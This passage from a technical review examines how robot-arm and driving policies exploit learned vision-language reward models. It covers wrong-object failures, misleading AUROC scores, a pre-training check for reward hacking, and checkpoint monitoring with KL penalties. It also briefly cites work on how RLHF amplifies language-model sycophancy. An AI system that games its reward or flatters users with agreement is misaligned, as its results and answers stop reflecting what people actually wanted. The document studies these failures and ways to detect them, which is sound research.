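The two RoboMimic tasks offer a rough check on whether false positives occur at random. Policies trained on these scores did especially badly with the can. If false positives were random, the can should have been easier to learn than the square nut, because the gap between the two rates was 0.74 for the can and 0.32 for the nut. The poor result with the can isn't proof, since the tasks differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect if training pushed policies toward the stage that the model misjudges.

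All these rates come from three successful demonstrations per task. The demonstrations contain none of the odd failures that a policy produces during training, so the real rate of false positives may have been much higher. Gumbsch and colleagues also designed the nut run to make hacking visible. In their other experiments, the model scored each episode only once, at the end, because they considered a query at every step impractical for real robots. Policies trained this way with the same unmodified model solved some Meta-World tasks, but far less often than policies trained with the true reward. The unmodified model was the baseline for their method, which rewrites the instruction before training.

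### Perceived and true success on 40 tasks

Schroeder and colleagues ran a much broader comparison for SOLE-R1, their model that reasons in text about a video and estimates progress on the task. It covered 40 tasks, six on a physical arm and 34 in four simulated benchmarks. Every policy began with random movements, and its only reward was the model's predictions. The researchers ran each simulated task three times and each physical task once.

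Policies trained with rewards from SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with seven for OpenAI's GPT-5 and five for Google's Gemini. Schroeder and colleagues prompted these two general-purpose models in the same way for every task. Policies trained with specialised reward models that give a score without written reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, almost never succeeded outside Meta-World.

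Many failures with GPT-5 and the two versions of Gemini that Schroeder and colleagues tested were reward hacking, with high perceived success and almost no true success. Most failures with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. The model usually rated the task as not done, which was correct, but its scores were too flat or noisy to guide the policy. In many of these failures, the predicted reward was also only weakly correlated with the true reward along the way.

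The contrast is probably real, but its size is somewhat uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues plot only the final policies, so it is unclear how much of the high scores came from training. Noise may also have inflated perceived success more for some models than for others. The plot leaves out RoboReward because its grades do not provide a dense reward. Schroeder and colleagues were also comparing rival models with their own, which had an output format and training designed for this use.

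To find out what the models were getting wrong, they reviewed a total of 100 simulation and hardware attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the state of a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
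| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first error occurs when the model misses an event such as a latch releasing or a button going down. The event may happen between two queries to the model, change only a few pixels, or take place behind the gripper. The reward then stays flat even though the arm has made progress, so training doesn't reinforce the movement.

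The second error is common in cluttered scenes where only one camera angle would show whether the arm has grasped an object or pushed it all the way in. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores in these cases, which makes it harder to exploit but also means the policy gets little reward for near misses it could learn from.

The remaining two errors raise the score. A gripper beside a handle looks much like a gripper about to open a door, and a model may raise the score because of the resemblance. SOLE-R1 usually gave a moderate score in these cases. The rival models more often confidently reported success, for example when they mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for one the arm had lifted. A policy can learn to produce such views by moving the robot's wrist camera or arranging the objects so that the model reports success. OpenAI's robot fooled its human evaluators in much the same way in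 2017.

The two errors that raise the score together account for 24% of the failures with SOLE-R1 and 56% to 60% of those with the other models. If the 100 attempts were spread evenly over the four models, the 42% and 9% in the fourth row represent roughly ten failures and two, and the smaller differences in the table mean little. The percentages also don't show how often each model misjudges ordinary video, because training had already steered each policy towards whatever its own reward model got wrong.

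### Model size against training data

These results suggest that larger reward models aren't necessarily hacked less. Policies mainly hacked the general-purpose models, which Schroeder and colleagues describe as much larger than SOLE-R1, which they built on a model with 8 billion parameters. In the driving experiments, too, the size of the CLIP model did not predict how well the car drove.

Training data seems to matter more than model size. Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 without its videos of unsuccessful attempts, using only expert videos, some with segments played in reverse. The model was the same size, but hacking became substantially more common because it gave too much credit to robot arms that were merely near the goal. Leaving out general training data on spatial relations and changes between images also led to more hacking. When they removed the written reasoning instead,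 the failures shifted towards weak signals. These tests are more informative about causes than the comparison with GPT-5 because the versions had the same base model and learning algorithm.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also compares two sizes of RoboReward, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on attempts that failed, partly succeeded or succeeded. On RoboReward's own benchmark, the larger version's grades were off by an average of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, against 0.85 for the smaller version. On videos that Liang and colleagues had recorded in new settings, the larger version was slightly worse at ranking the attempts. Its rank correlation with the correct order was 0.47, against 0.50 for the smaller version.

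This does not contradict the kneeling result, which compared CLIP models on a pose that can be judged from a single image. For tasks that depend on contact, hidden objects or short events, a larger model may simply give more confident scores for things the images don't show.

### Physical arms and the wrong object

There is much less evidence from hardware. Schroeder and colleagues did only one training run per task on their physical arm, and their review of errors does not separate those runs from the simulated ones, so it can't show how often policies hacked a reward on hardware.

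Gumbsch and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a real arm, already holding a lid, had to place it on a pot. They trained three policies for each source of reward. The unmodified vision-language model produced frequent false positives, and policies trained on its rewards did substantially worse than those trained on the true outcome. After about 100 episodes, their success rate was 20% below that of policies trained with the rewritten instruction. The false positives slowed or limited learning here, whereas they destroyed it in the simulated nut run. The true outcome was measured only by the gripper's position, so a trial counted as a success if the gripper came within a few centimetres of the target, whether or not the lid was properly seated.

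Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward frequently gave its highest grade when a robot arm picked up an object that the instruction had not named. They started with π0, a general-purpose robot policy pretrained on a large set of recordings, which completed their first task in 20% of attempts. After up to 45 minutes of further training on a physical arm, the success rate rose to 85% with rewards from their own model, Robometer, and to 55% with rewards from RoboReward. They attribute the difference mainly to RoboReward's wrong-object errors.

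Such a mistake also ended the episode, because the reward model also determined when an episode was over. An arm that picked up the wrong object received the maximum reward and had no chance to put the object down and try the right one. The training algorithm then treated the whole attempt as an example to follow.

The harm was greater on a second, two-stage task, where the reward model decided when the arm should move on to stage two. A false positive could send it ahead with stage one unfinished. Policies trained on Robometer improved from π0's initial 20% to 70%, while those trained on RoboReward ended at 20%.

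The first task is less clearly a case of hacking, because the true performance of the policy trained on RoboReward rose from 20% to 55%. Liang and colleagues write that the reward reinforced the wrong behaviour, but they do not report how often the arm picked up the wrong object before and after training. The share of such attempts may have grown, or the reward may just have failed to correct an error that π0 already made. Luo and colleagues counted wrong drawers, a failure of the same kind, and did find an increase.

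Each success rate also comes from only 20 attempts, so 85% against 55% means 17 successes against 11. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in twelve. The gap on the two-stage task, 14 successes against 4, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Liang and colleagues also used RoboReward outside its original purpose. They note that it was trained to grade whole attempts and mainly suits a single reward at the end, but they used it to guide the arm during the attempt and decide when to stop. Some of its false positives may therefore come from this use. They had an interest in the outcome, since RoboReward was the strongest competitor to their own model.

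They also compared the two models in offline training, in which a policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. On a different physical arm, policies trained on RoboReward did about as well as those rewarded only for success. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave high rewards to poor attempts there too. But a policy trained offline cannot try new actions and discover more of these errors, which may be why they did less damage than on the two-stage task.

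When Schroeder and colleagues tested Robometer, the better model in these experiments, it was among the specialised models that produced almost no success outside Meta-World. The policies' starting points probably explain much of the difference. π0 already completed one attempt in five, so Robometer only had to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The policies in Schroeder and colleagues' tests started with random movements, so the reward had to guide them to a first success.

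## Testing a reward model before training a policy on it

Engineers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores with the true outcomes of recorded attempts, and there is some evidence that this works. In *RoboReward*, which introduced the reward model of that name, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how far scores were from the correct ones for several checkpoints of one model, from before fine-tuning to late in it. They then used these checkpoints to train policies in three simulated tasks. The more accurate checkpoints produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on two simulated tasks, where the versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better also led to faster learning.

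Both groups judged policies by success rate, which does not show how a policy fails. Luo and colleagues showed in a preprint that a policy can act on the wrong object more often as training proceeds, even when the reward model has passed the accuracy test and the success rate is rising. In what they call a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name, and the task fails.

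### Success and wrong drawers rose together

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. All remaining failed attempts count as other failures, and most of these make little progress.

The initial policy was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. It had learned from demonstrations and had never received a learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and the only reward was Robometer's probability of success at the end of each attempt. The control runs instead used the simulator's completion signal, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and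 capped at 1. Luo and colleagues tested every trained policy on the same 512 episodes.

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
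| Completion signal (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published recipe penalizes the policy at every step, penalizes it less when Robometer estimates more progress, and stops once the success probability passes 0.6. All three learned rewards raised both outcomes. The control's small increase in wrong-object failures is within its margin of error.

Among episodes that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55% were successes before training, 52% after Robometer training, and 66% after training on the completion signal. Robometer training therefore made the arm pull a drawer out more often, but did not make it better at choosing the right one.

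After Luo and colleagues added three more runs for each reward, wrong-object failures still rose 8.3 points more in policies trained on Robometer than in the controls. A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 comparisons. The failure count excludes successes in which the arm also pulled out the upper drawer. The share of all episodes in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 points with Robometer training and by 5.0 points with the control.

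A second study started from a policy already partly trained on learned rewards. Further training with Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Luo and colleagues compared the same test episodes before and after this training. They found that 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. Training had therefore turned attempts that achieved nothing into attempts that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one.

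They also ran the policies from the first study on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials each for the initial policy and the two kinds of trained policy. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. The success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. The trained policies differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Because all the training took place in simulation, the trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real arm but do not test what training on real images would produce.

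### Why the accuracy test missed it

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every success outscores every failure, and random scores would give 0.5.

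On the initial policy's 512 episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks respectable. The failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so a randomly chosen failure is a wrong-object failure with probability $\lambda = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. The overall AUROC is an average with these weights:

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}} = 0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

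Robometer did little better than chance at distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures, though it distinguished successes from other failures well. The overall figure obscures this because wrong-object failures have little weight in it. It would have been 0.93 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure below every success, and still 0.76 if it had scored every one above every success.

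The overall AUROC also depends on which policy produced the episodes. After Robometer training, wrong-object failures made up about a third of all failures. With the same reward model and the same two component values, the overall AUROC would then be about 0.78. Research on language models has found related problems. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ from those of the policy being trained. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies.

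A model's average score can hide poor performance on some subsets of the data, a problem that medical imaging researchers call hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers visually different tumours, and *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

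Luo and colleagues rescored the same drawer videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer was getting wrong. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the arm opened the middle drawer should have scored lower, but their average rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Scores for videos of the upper drawer opening stayed at about 0.6. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of action but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

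Robometer's training may explain this. Liang and colleagues paired videos with instructions from other tasks and set the target progress to zero. In a collection of a million recordings, another task's instruction will usually name a different action, so a model can get most of these pairs right without identifying the object. Their test of matching instructions to videos may have been easy for the same reason, because it used randomly sampled tasks. RoboReward's training data included near-miss instructions for the same video, yet in the drawer task RoboReward-8B gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95.

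Luo and colleagues also cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the more general point that a reward model with low prediction error can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's true return and the best achievable return. Suppose a driving reward model is exact except that it overrates a car parked on an empty road by 0.5. If one test frame in a thousand shows such a car, the average error is only 0.0005, but a policy that learns to park there receives the extra 0.5 in every frame.

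### Which outcomes become more frequent

To predict which outcomes will grow, Luo and colleagues start from training with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's behaviour away from that of the initial policy. Let $\tau$ stand for one complete execution, $r(\tau)$ for its reward and $\pi_0$ for the initial policy. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

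where $\beta$ sets the price of deviating. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one execution to another can improve the total. This requires $r(\tau) - \beta \log[\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)]$ to have the same value for every execution. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two executions, $Z$ cancels, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, also points out:

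$$\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau_1)}{\pi_\beta(\tau_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(\tau_1)}{\pi_0(\tau_2)}\, e^{(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))/\beta}$$

Only the difference in reward matters, so whether an execution becomes more frequent depends on the others it competes with.

Under weak optimisation, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Adding up all executions with outcome $c$ gives its new frequency:

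$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward of that outcome, and $\bar r$ is the mean over all the initial policy's executions. An outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

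In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. With $\beta = 4$, the formula raises successes from 17.2% to $17.2 \times (1 + 0.32/4) \approx 18.6\%$ and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to $14.1 \times (1 + 0.29/4) \approx 15.1\%$. The other failures, whose mean score is about 0.18, become less common. Wrong-object failures increase because their mean score is above the overall mean, even though it is below the mean for successes.

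The overall mean score rises as the low-scoring failures disappear, and wrong-object failures start to decline only when that mean passes 0.61. If every execution earned exactly the mean score for its outcome, wrong-object failures would reach about 37% of executions before declining, and other failures would by then have fallen to 4%.

Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues also applied the exponential formula to the 512 individual episodes. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. For the completion signal, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, a change small enough to be chance. These size estimates were not available before training, because they used a $\beta$ chosen to match the reward gained during training. The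 formula also only redistributes probability among behaviours the initial policy already showed, whereas training can produce new ones.

### When success falls

Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. Suppose every success scores 0.64, while half of the wrong-object failures score 0.2 and half score 1.0. The failures have the lower mean, 0.6. But with $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of an execution that scores 1.0 grows by a factor of $e^{0.36/0.05} \approx 1{,}300$ relative to one that scores 0.64, so training would replace successes with the high-scoring failures.

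Robometer's scores had this problem. Among nearly 21,000 episodes from the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring episodes were wrong-object failures. To test stronger selection, Luo and colleagues froze a diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of random numbers for the policy to refine. The selector could favor the sequences that scored best. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4, while the mean Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79.

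Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern, in which the proxy reward rises as the true reward collapses. It is visible in the success rate, unlike the rise in wrong drawers under weaker optimisation.

### Which executions compete

Comparing wrong-object failures with the overall mean assumes that such a failure could replace any other execution. This was reasonable for the drawers but not for a second task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube lay nearby, either blue or almost the same red.

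The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when the cubes swapped places, it usually picked from the same spot and stacked the other cube. Training could easily make it pick from the other position, but this would replace correct stacks with wrong ones or the reverse. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the mean rewards of wrong-object and correct stacks.

Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. When the near-red decoy was in the favoured position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on its scores would increase wrong stacks. Over three training runs, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes, whereas training on true success eliminated them.

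With the two cubes swapped, Robometer's scores averaged 0.73 for correct stacks and 0.52 for wrong ones. The researchers predicted that training on these scores would not increase wrong stacks, and it eliminated them. Luck played a large part in this result, because the target happened to lie where Robometer's scores were higher. Testing only this arrangement would have made the reward model look safe.

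In a third arrangement, the decoy was in the favoured position but was blue in half of the episodes. Robometer gave wrong stacks of the blue cube an average score of only 0.17. The policy used much the same positions for both colours, so the outcome depended on the average score over both, which was about 0.45 for wrong stacks and 0.67 for correct ones. Wrong stacks again disappeared, even in the episodes with the near-red decoy, although the scores from those episodes alone would have suggested an increase.

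If the researchers had compared wrong stacks with all executions, as in the drawer task, they would have predicted an increase in all three arrangements and been wrong about two. An engineer therefore needs to find out which behaviors the initial policy can substitute for which others, for example by swapping objects and checking whether the policy's choices follow the objects.

### The check and its record

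Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation episodes.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the executions they compete with.

In these studies, the check took between 120 and 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label each execution from the objects' positions. For a physical robot, a person can label that many videos by hand.

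They applied the check in nine studies. Two of these used a repaired Robometer reward, which scores frames re-rendered with the unnamed objects back in their original places.

| Study | Mean reward, wrong-object failures | Mean reward, competing executions | Predicted increase | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
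| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
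| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

\* Prediction made after training.

All nine predictions held relative to the control runs. In the fifth row, wrong-object failures rose by about two points, but they rose by the same amount in the controls.

The nine successes are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because all the studies come from one team and two tasks, and four of them share one initial policy. In the drawer task, most attempts achieve little and lower the overall mean. Nearly any failure that looks like progress will score above that mean, so a flag was likely from the start. The four predictions of no increase are more informative, but two of them concern the repaired reward, which the team designed to remove this error.

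The size of the gap in mean reward doesn't predict the size of the increase. Robometer's recipe, with a gap of 0.07, produced about the same increase as the plain Robometer reward, with a gap of 0.29. The two rewards have different scales, so a designer should use only the sign of the gap.

Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to score the videos of the initial policy on the physical arm. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes 0.34, while the average over all trials was 0.10. Only ten of the 120 trials were wrong-object failures, but the wide gap suggests that Robometer makes the same mistake on real images.

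### What the check can miss

The check can only test for types of failure that someone has already named. If the labels had been only "success" and "failure", the drawer task would have passed, because failures as a whole scored below the mean. Watching the highest-scoring failures, which training is most likely to favour, would help an engineer find types that nobody had thought of.

The check also requires the failure to occur in the initial policy's executions. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its initial frequency. Under the exponential formula, a failure with $p = 0$ can never appear, but real training can discover one, and then the check gives no warning. The check can also miss rare failures. If 1% of executions contain a certain failure, a sample of 120 has a 30% chance of including none. If the policy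 starts with random movements, as in the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, its executions may contain almost nothing meaningful to label.

A pass also applies only to weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger. Comparing the highest scores for each outcome, as well as the means, would reveal some of these cases. If the check flags a reward model, gentler training doesn't fix the problem, because wrong-object failures grew steadily with distance from the initial policy.

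Finally, the exponential formula treats the policy as if it could choose among complete executions, but in traffic the outcome also depends on other vehicles. If a drive ended well because another car happened to brake, training the policy cannot make that chance event more likely.

### A constructed example with a parked car

Luo and colleagues tested the check only on robot arms. This example applies it to driving, with invented numbers. Suppose an initial policy has learned from recorded drives in CARLA, and the designer plans to train it further on a similarity score. As in the earlier example, a parked car earns 0.6 per step, a moving car earns 0.7, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the car crashes, the drive ends after 50 steps.

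| Outcome | Share of drives | Mean score per frame | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving and completes its routes | 50% | 0.7 | 70 |
| Parks on a clear road | 10% | 0.6 | 60 |
| Crashes | 40% | 0.7 | 28 |
| All drives | 100% | 0.69 | 52 |

Parked drives have a return of 60, above the overall mean of 52, so the check flags the reward. Training would make both parking and successful driving more common, because either can replace crashes. Yet the AUROC is 1, because every successful drive has a higher return than every failure.

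The designer must compare returns here, because comparing mean scores per frame would lead to the opposite conclusion. Parked cars score 0.6 per frame, below the average of 0.69.

The result also depends on the initial policy. If it completed its routes in 80% of drives, parked in 10% and crashed in 10%, the mean return would be about 65. Parking would then score below the mean, and the same reward would pass the test. But the policy may still crash often in some places, such as busy junctions. If it can recognise a junction, it can learn to park only there, so the designer should repeat the comparison for each kind of scene.

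A car should be labeled as parked only if it is standing still with a clear road ahead. The simulator can use the distance to the vehicle in front to distinguish a parked car from one waiting behind a stopped vehicle.

The check would be much less useful for a policy trained from scratch, because the car may hardly move at first. If the car stays parked in 98% of its drives, the overall mean return is almost the same as the return from parking, and there are no successful drives to compare.

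## Limiting and monitoring optimisation during training

A reward model that passes the check on the initial policy can still fail during training. Engineers therefore need to measure the policy's behaviour throughout, and to decide in advance which results would make them stop training.

### What to record at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy. At regular intervals, the engineer should run the latest one on a fixed set of evaluation episodes and record:

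- the return from the learned score, separately from the task reward
- the true outcome, from the simulator or from human labels
- the number of failures of each named kind
- the distance from the initial policy.

In their second drawer study, Luo and colleagues did this after every ten rounds of training, using the same 512 starting conditions each time. The number of episodes matters because failures can be infrequent. If the true failure rate is 14%, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1.5 percentage points with 512 episodes and 5 points with 50.

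For a driving policy, the failure categories should separate getting stuck from leaving the lane, and the log should include both raw and rescaled similarity scores.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is easy to compute for many policies. If a policy draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\pi(o)$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, its divergence from the initial policy at observation $o$ is

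$$\frac{(\mu_\pi(o) - \mu_0(o))^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a shift of 0.1 in the average steering angle gives a divergence of 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The engineer averages this divergence over the observations collected under the current policy. Luo and colleagues used a diffusion policy that refines each movement in five noisy steps, so they summed the divergence over those steps.

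### Reading the curves

| Pattern | Learned score | True success | Named failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy learns the task | Rises | Rises | Fall or stay level |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls or stays low | Often one kind spreads |
| Growing wrong-object failures | Rises | Rises | Wrong-object failures rise |
| Signal-limited failure | Stays low or flat | Stays low | Change little |
| The reward model misses successes | Stays low or flat | Rises, driven by the task reward | Fall |
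| The reward model scores everything highly | High from the start | Stays low | Change little |

A policy stuck in a local optimum can produce the same training curves as a hacking policy, with a return that rises and then levels off while success stays low. Comparing the policy's return with the return that the reward model gives an expert distinguishes the two cases.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an experiment with cars merging onto a highway. The goal was short commutes, but the policy was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed traffic on the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp so that the many cars on the main road could keep their speed. This raised the reward, but it also made the average commute longer because the car on the ramp never got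 anywhere. The driving policy was reward hacking, although the reward it exploited was a handwritten formula rather than a learned one.

In the other study, *Act to Reason* (2021), cars also sometimes stayed on the ramp after the traffic had cleared, which the researchers describe as getting stuck in a local extremum. The reward penalised waiting there, so the average reward dropped suddenly whenever this happened, and random exploration eventually got the cars moving again. The stationary cars in the two studies might look alike on video, but the car in the first study had found a way to raise its reward, while the car in *Act to Reason* was losing reward.

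The learned score alone is not enough to detect hacking. In another traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues gave policies finer control over acceleration, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In four of their nine settings, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, with little sign of this in smaller networks. These experiments compared separately trained policies, so they don't show how quickly a single run can go wrong, but they are a reason not to space checkpoints too far apart.

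### Early stopping and choosing a checkpoint

In language models, overoptimisation means that the true reward peaks and then declines as training continues. Gao and colleagues studied it in 2022 by training on one reward model and using a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. As optimisation continued, the first model's score kept rising while the stand-in score peaked and then fell. In a similar setup used by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a limit lowered the stand-in score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

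Early stopping ends training near the point where the true outcome peaks. The engineer has to measure the true outcome to find that point, because the learned score may keep rising past it.

Some failures become more common while the success rate is still rising. In Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, average success and wrong-object failures were both highest at the last checkpoint. A rule that stopped training when success fell would never have triggered, and choosing the checkpoint with the most successes would have selected the one with the most wrong-object failures. Engineers should therefore set a separate limit on wrong-object failures before training, such as a maximum increase of three points over the initial policy.

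Choosing a checkpoint after training has much the same effect as stopping early, and it can make a reward look better than it is. If Huang and colleagues chose the best VLM-RL checkpoints by actual driving performance, for example, their test results reflect that selection as well as the reward. A run that peaked at 90% success and ended at 20% would then be reported as 90%. In the merging study, the researchers tested the last five saved models in simulation and kept the one with the fewest accidents.

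Selecting the best checkpoint also favours lucky results. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and each drives ten routes once. By chance alone, the best will score about 83% on average. On new routes, it would average 60%.

Using a selected checkpoint is acceptable if the engineer tests it on routes that played no part in the selection and also reports the final checkpoint. Luo and colleagues decided in advance to report the policy from the last round, so they did not have to select a checkpoint.

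### What a KL penalty can limit

Early stopping limits how long the policy trains, while a KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the initial policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that moves 2 nats away loses 0.2, so the move raises the penalised reward only if it increases the learned reward by more than 0.2.

If $\beta$ is too small, the penalty has little effect. Luo and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 in the run where they trained only a selector and most episodes came to end in wrong-object failures. Even a selector that always chose the same one of its 24 sequences would have been only $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$ nats from the initial one, giving a penalty of about 0.13, while the mean Robometer score rose by 0.49. The training algorithm also rescaled the rewards in a way that further weakened the penalty.

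Limiting the size of each update does not limit how far the policy moves in total. When Luo and colleagues trained the full diffusion policy, they adjusted the learning rate to keep each update small, but the updates added up. These are the averages over the five Robometer runs in the second drawer study, with changes in percentage points.

| Training round | KL distance per decision (nats) | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
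|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures grew with distance at every checkpoint. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimisation only slows their growth. The table also suggests that stopping early would not have given a better trade-off, since there were about 0.6 extra wrong-object failures per extra success at round 10, compared with 0.45 at round 40.

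The final increase of 3.8 points has a margin of error of 3 points, so the smaller increases before it could be due to chance. The runs also had no penalty on total distance, and an early checkpoint may behave differently from a policy fully trained under a strong penalty. But the tilt rule predicts the same direction of change in both cases.

A distance that is safe for one reward and initial policy may be unsafe for another. Luo and colleagues also trained policies on Robometer's score multiplied by the output of a separate success classifier. These policies moved slightly further, 2.38 nats, yet their success rate rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures fell by 0.6 points. In the first drawer study, Robometer training moved the policy 2.46 nats and increased wrong-object failures by 10.2 points.

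A KL penalty also helps only if the initial policy is worth staying close to. If a car starts with random steering and braking, a strong penalty would mostly preserve the randomness. The designer could first train the car to imitate recorded drives and use the resulting policy as the reference.

### Penalising changes in what the policy visits

Small changes in a policy's actions can lead to large changes in where it ends up. In a constructed example, an initial policy on a clear road parks for no reason with probability 0.0005 per step and, once parked, pulls away with probability 0.05 per step, so it is parked about 1% of the time. A second policy is identical except that it never pulls away, so it eventually parks for good. Yet the KL divergence between their actions is only $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats per step, because the initial policy, once parked, also stays parked with probability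 0.95 per step.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence from the initial policy's occupancy measure $\mu_0$:

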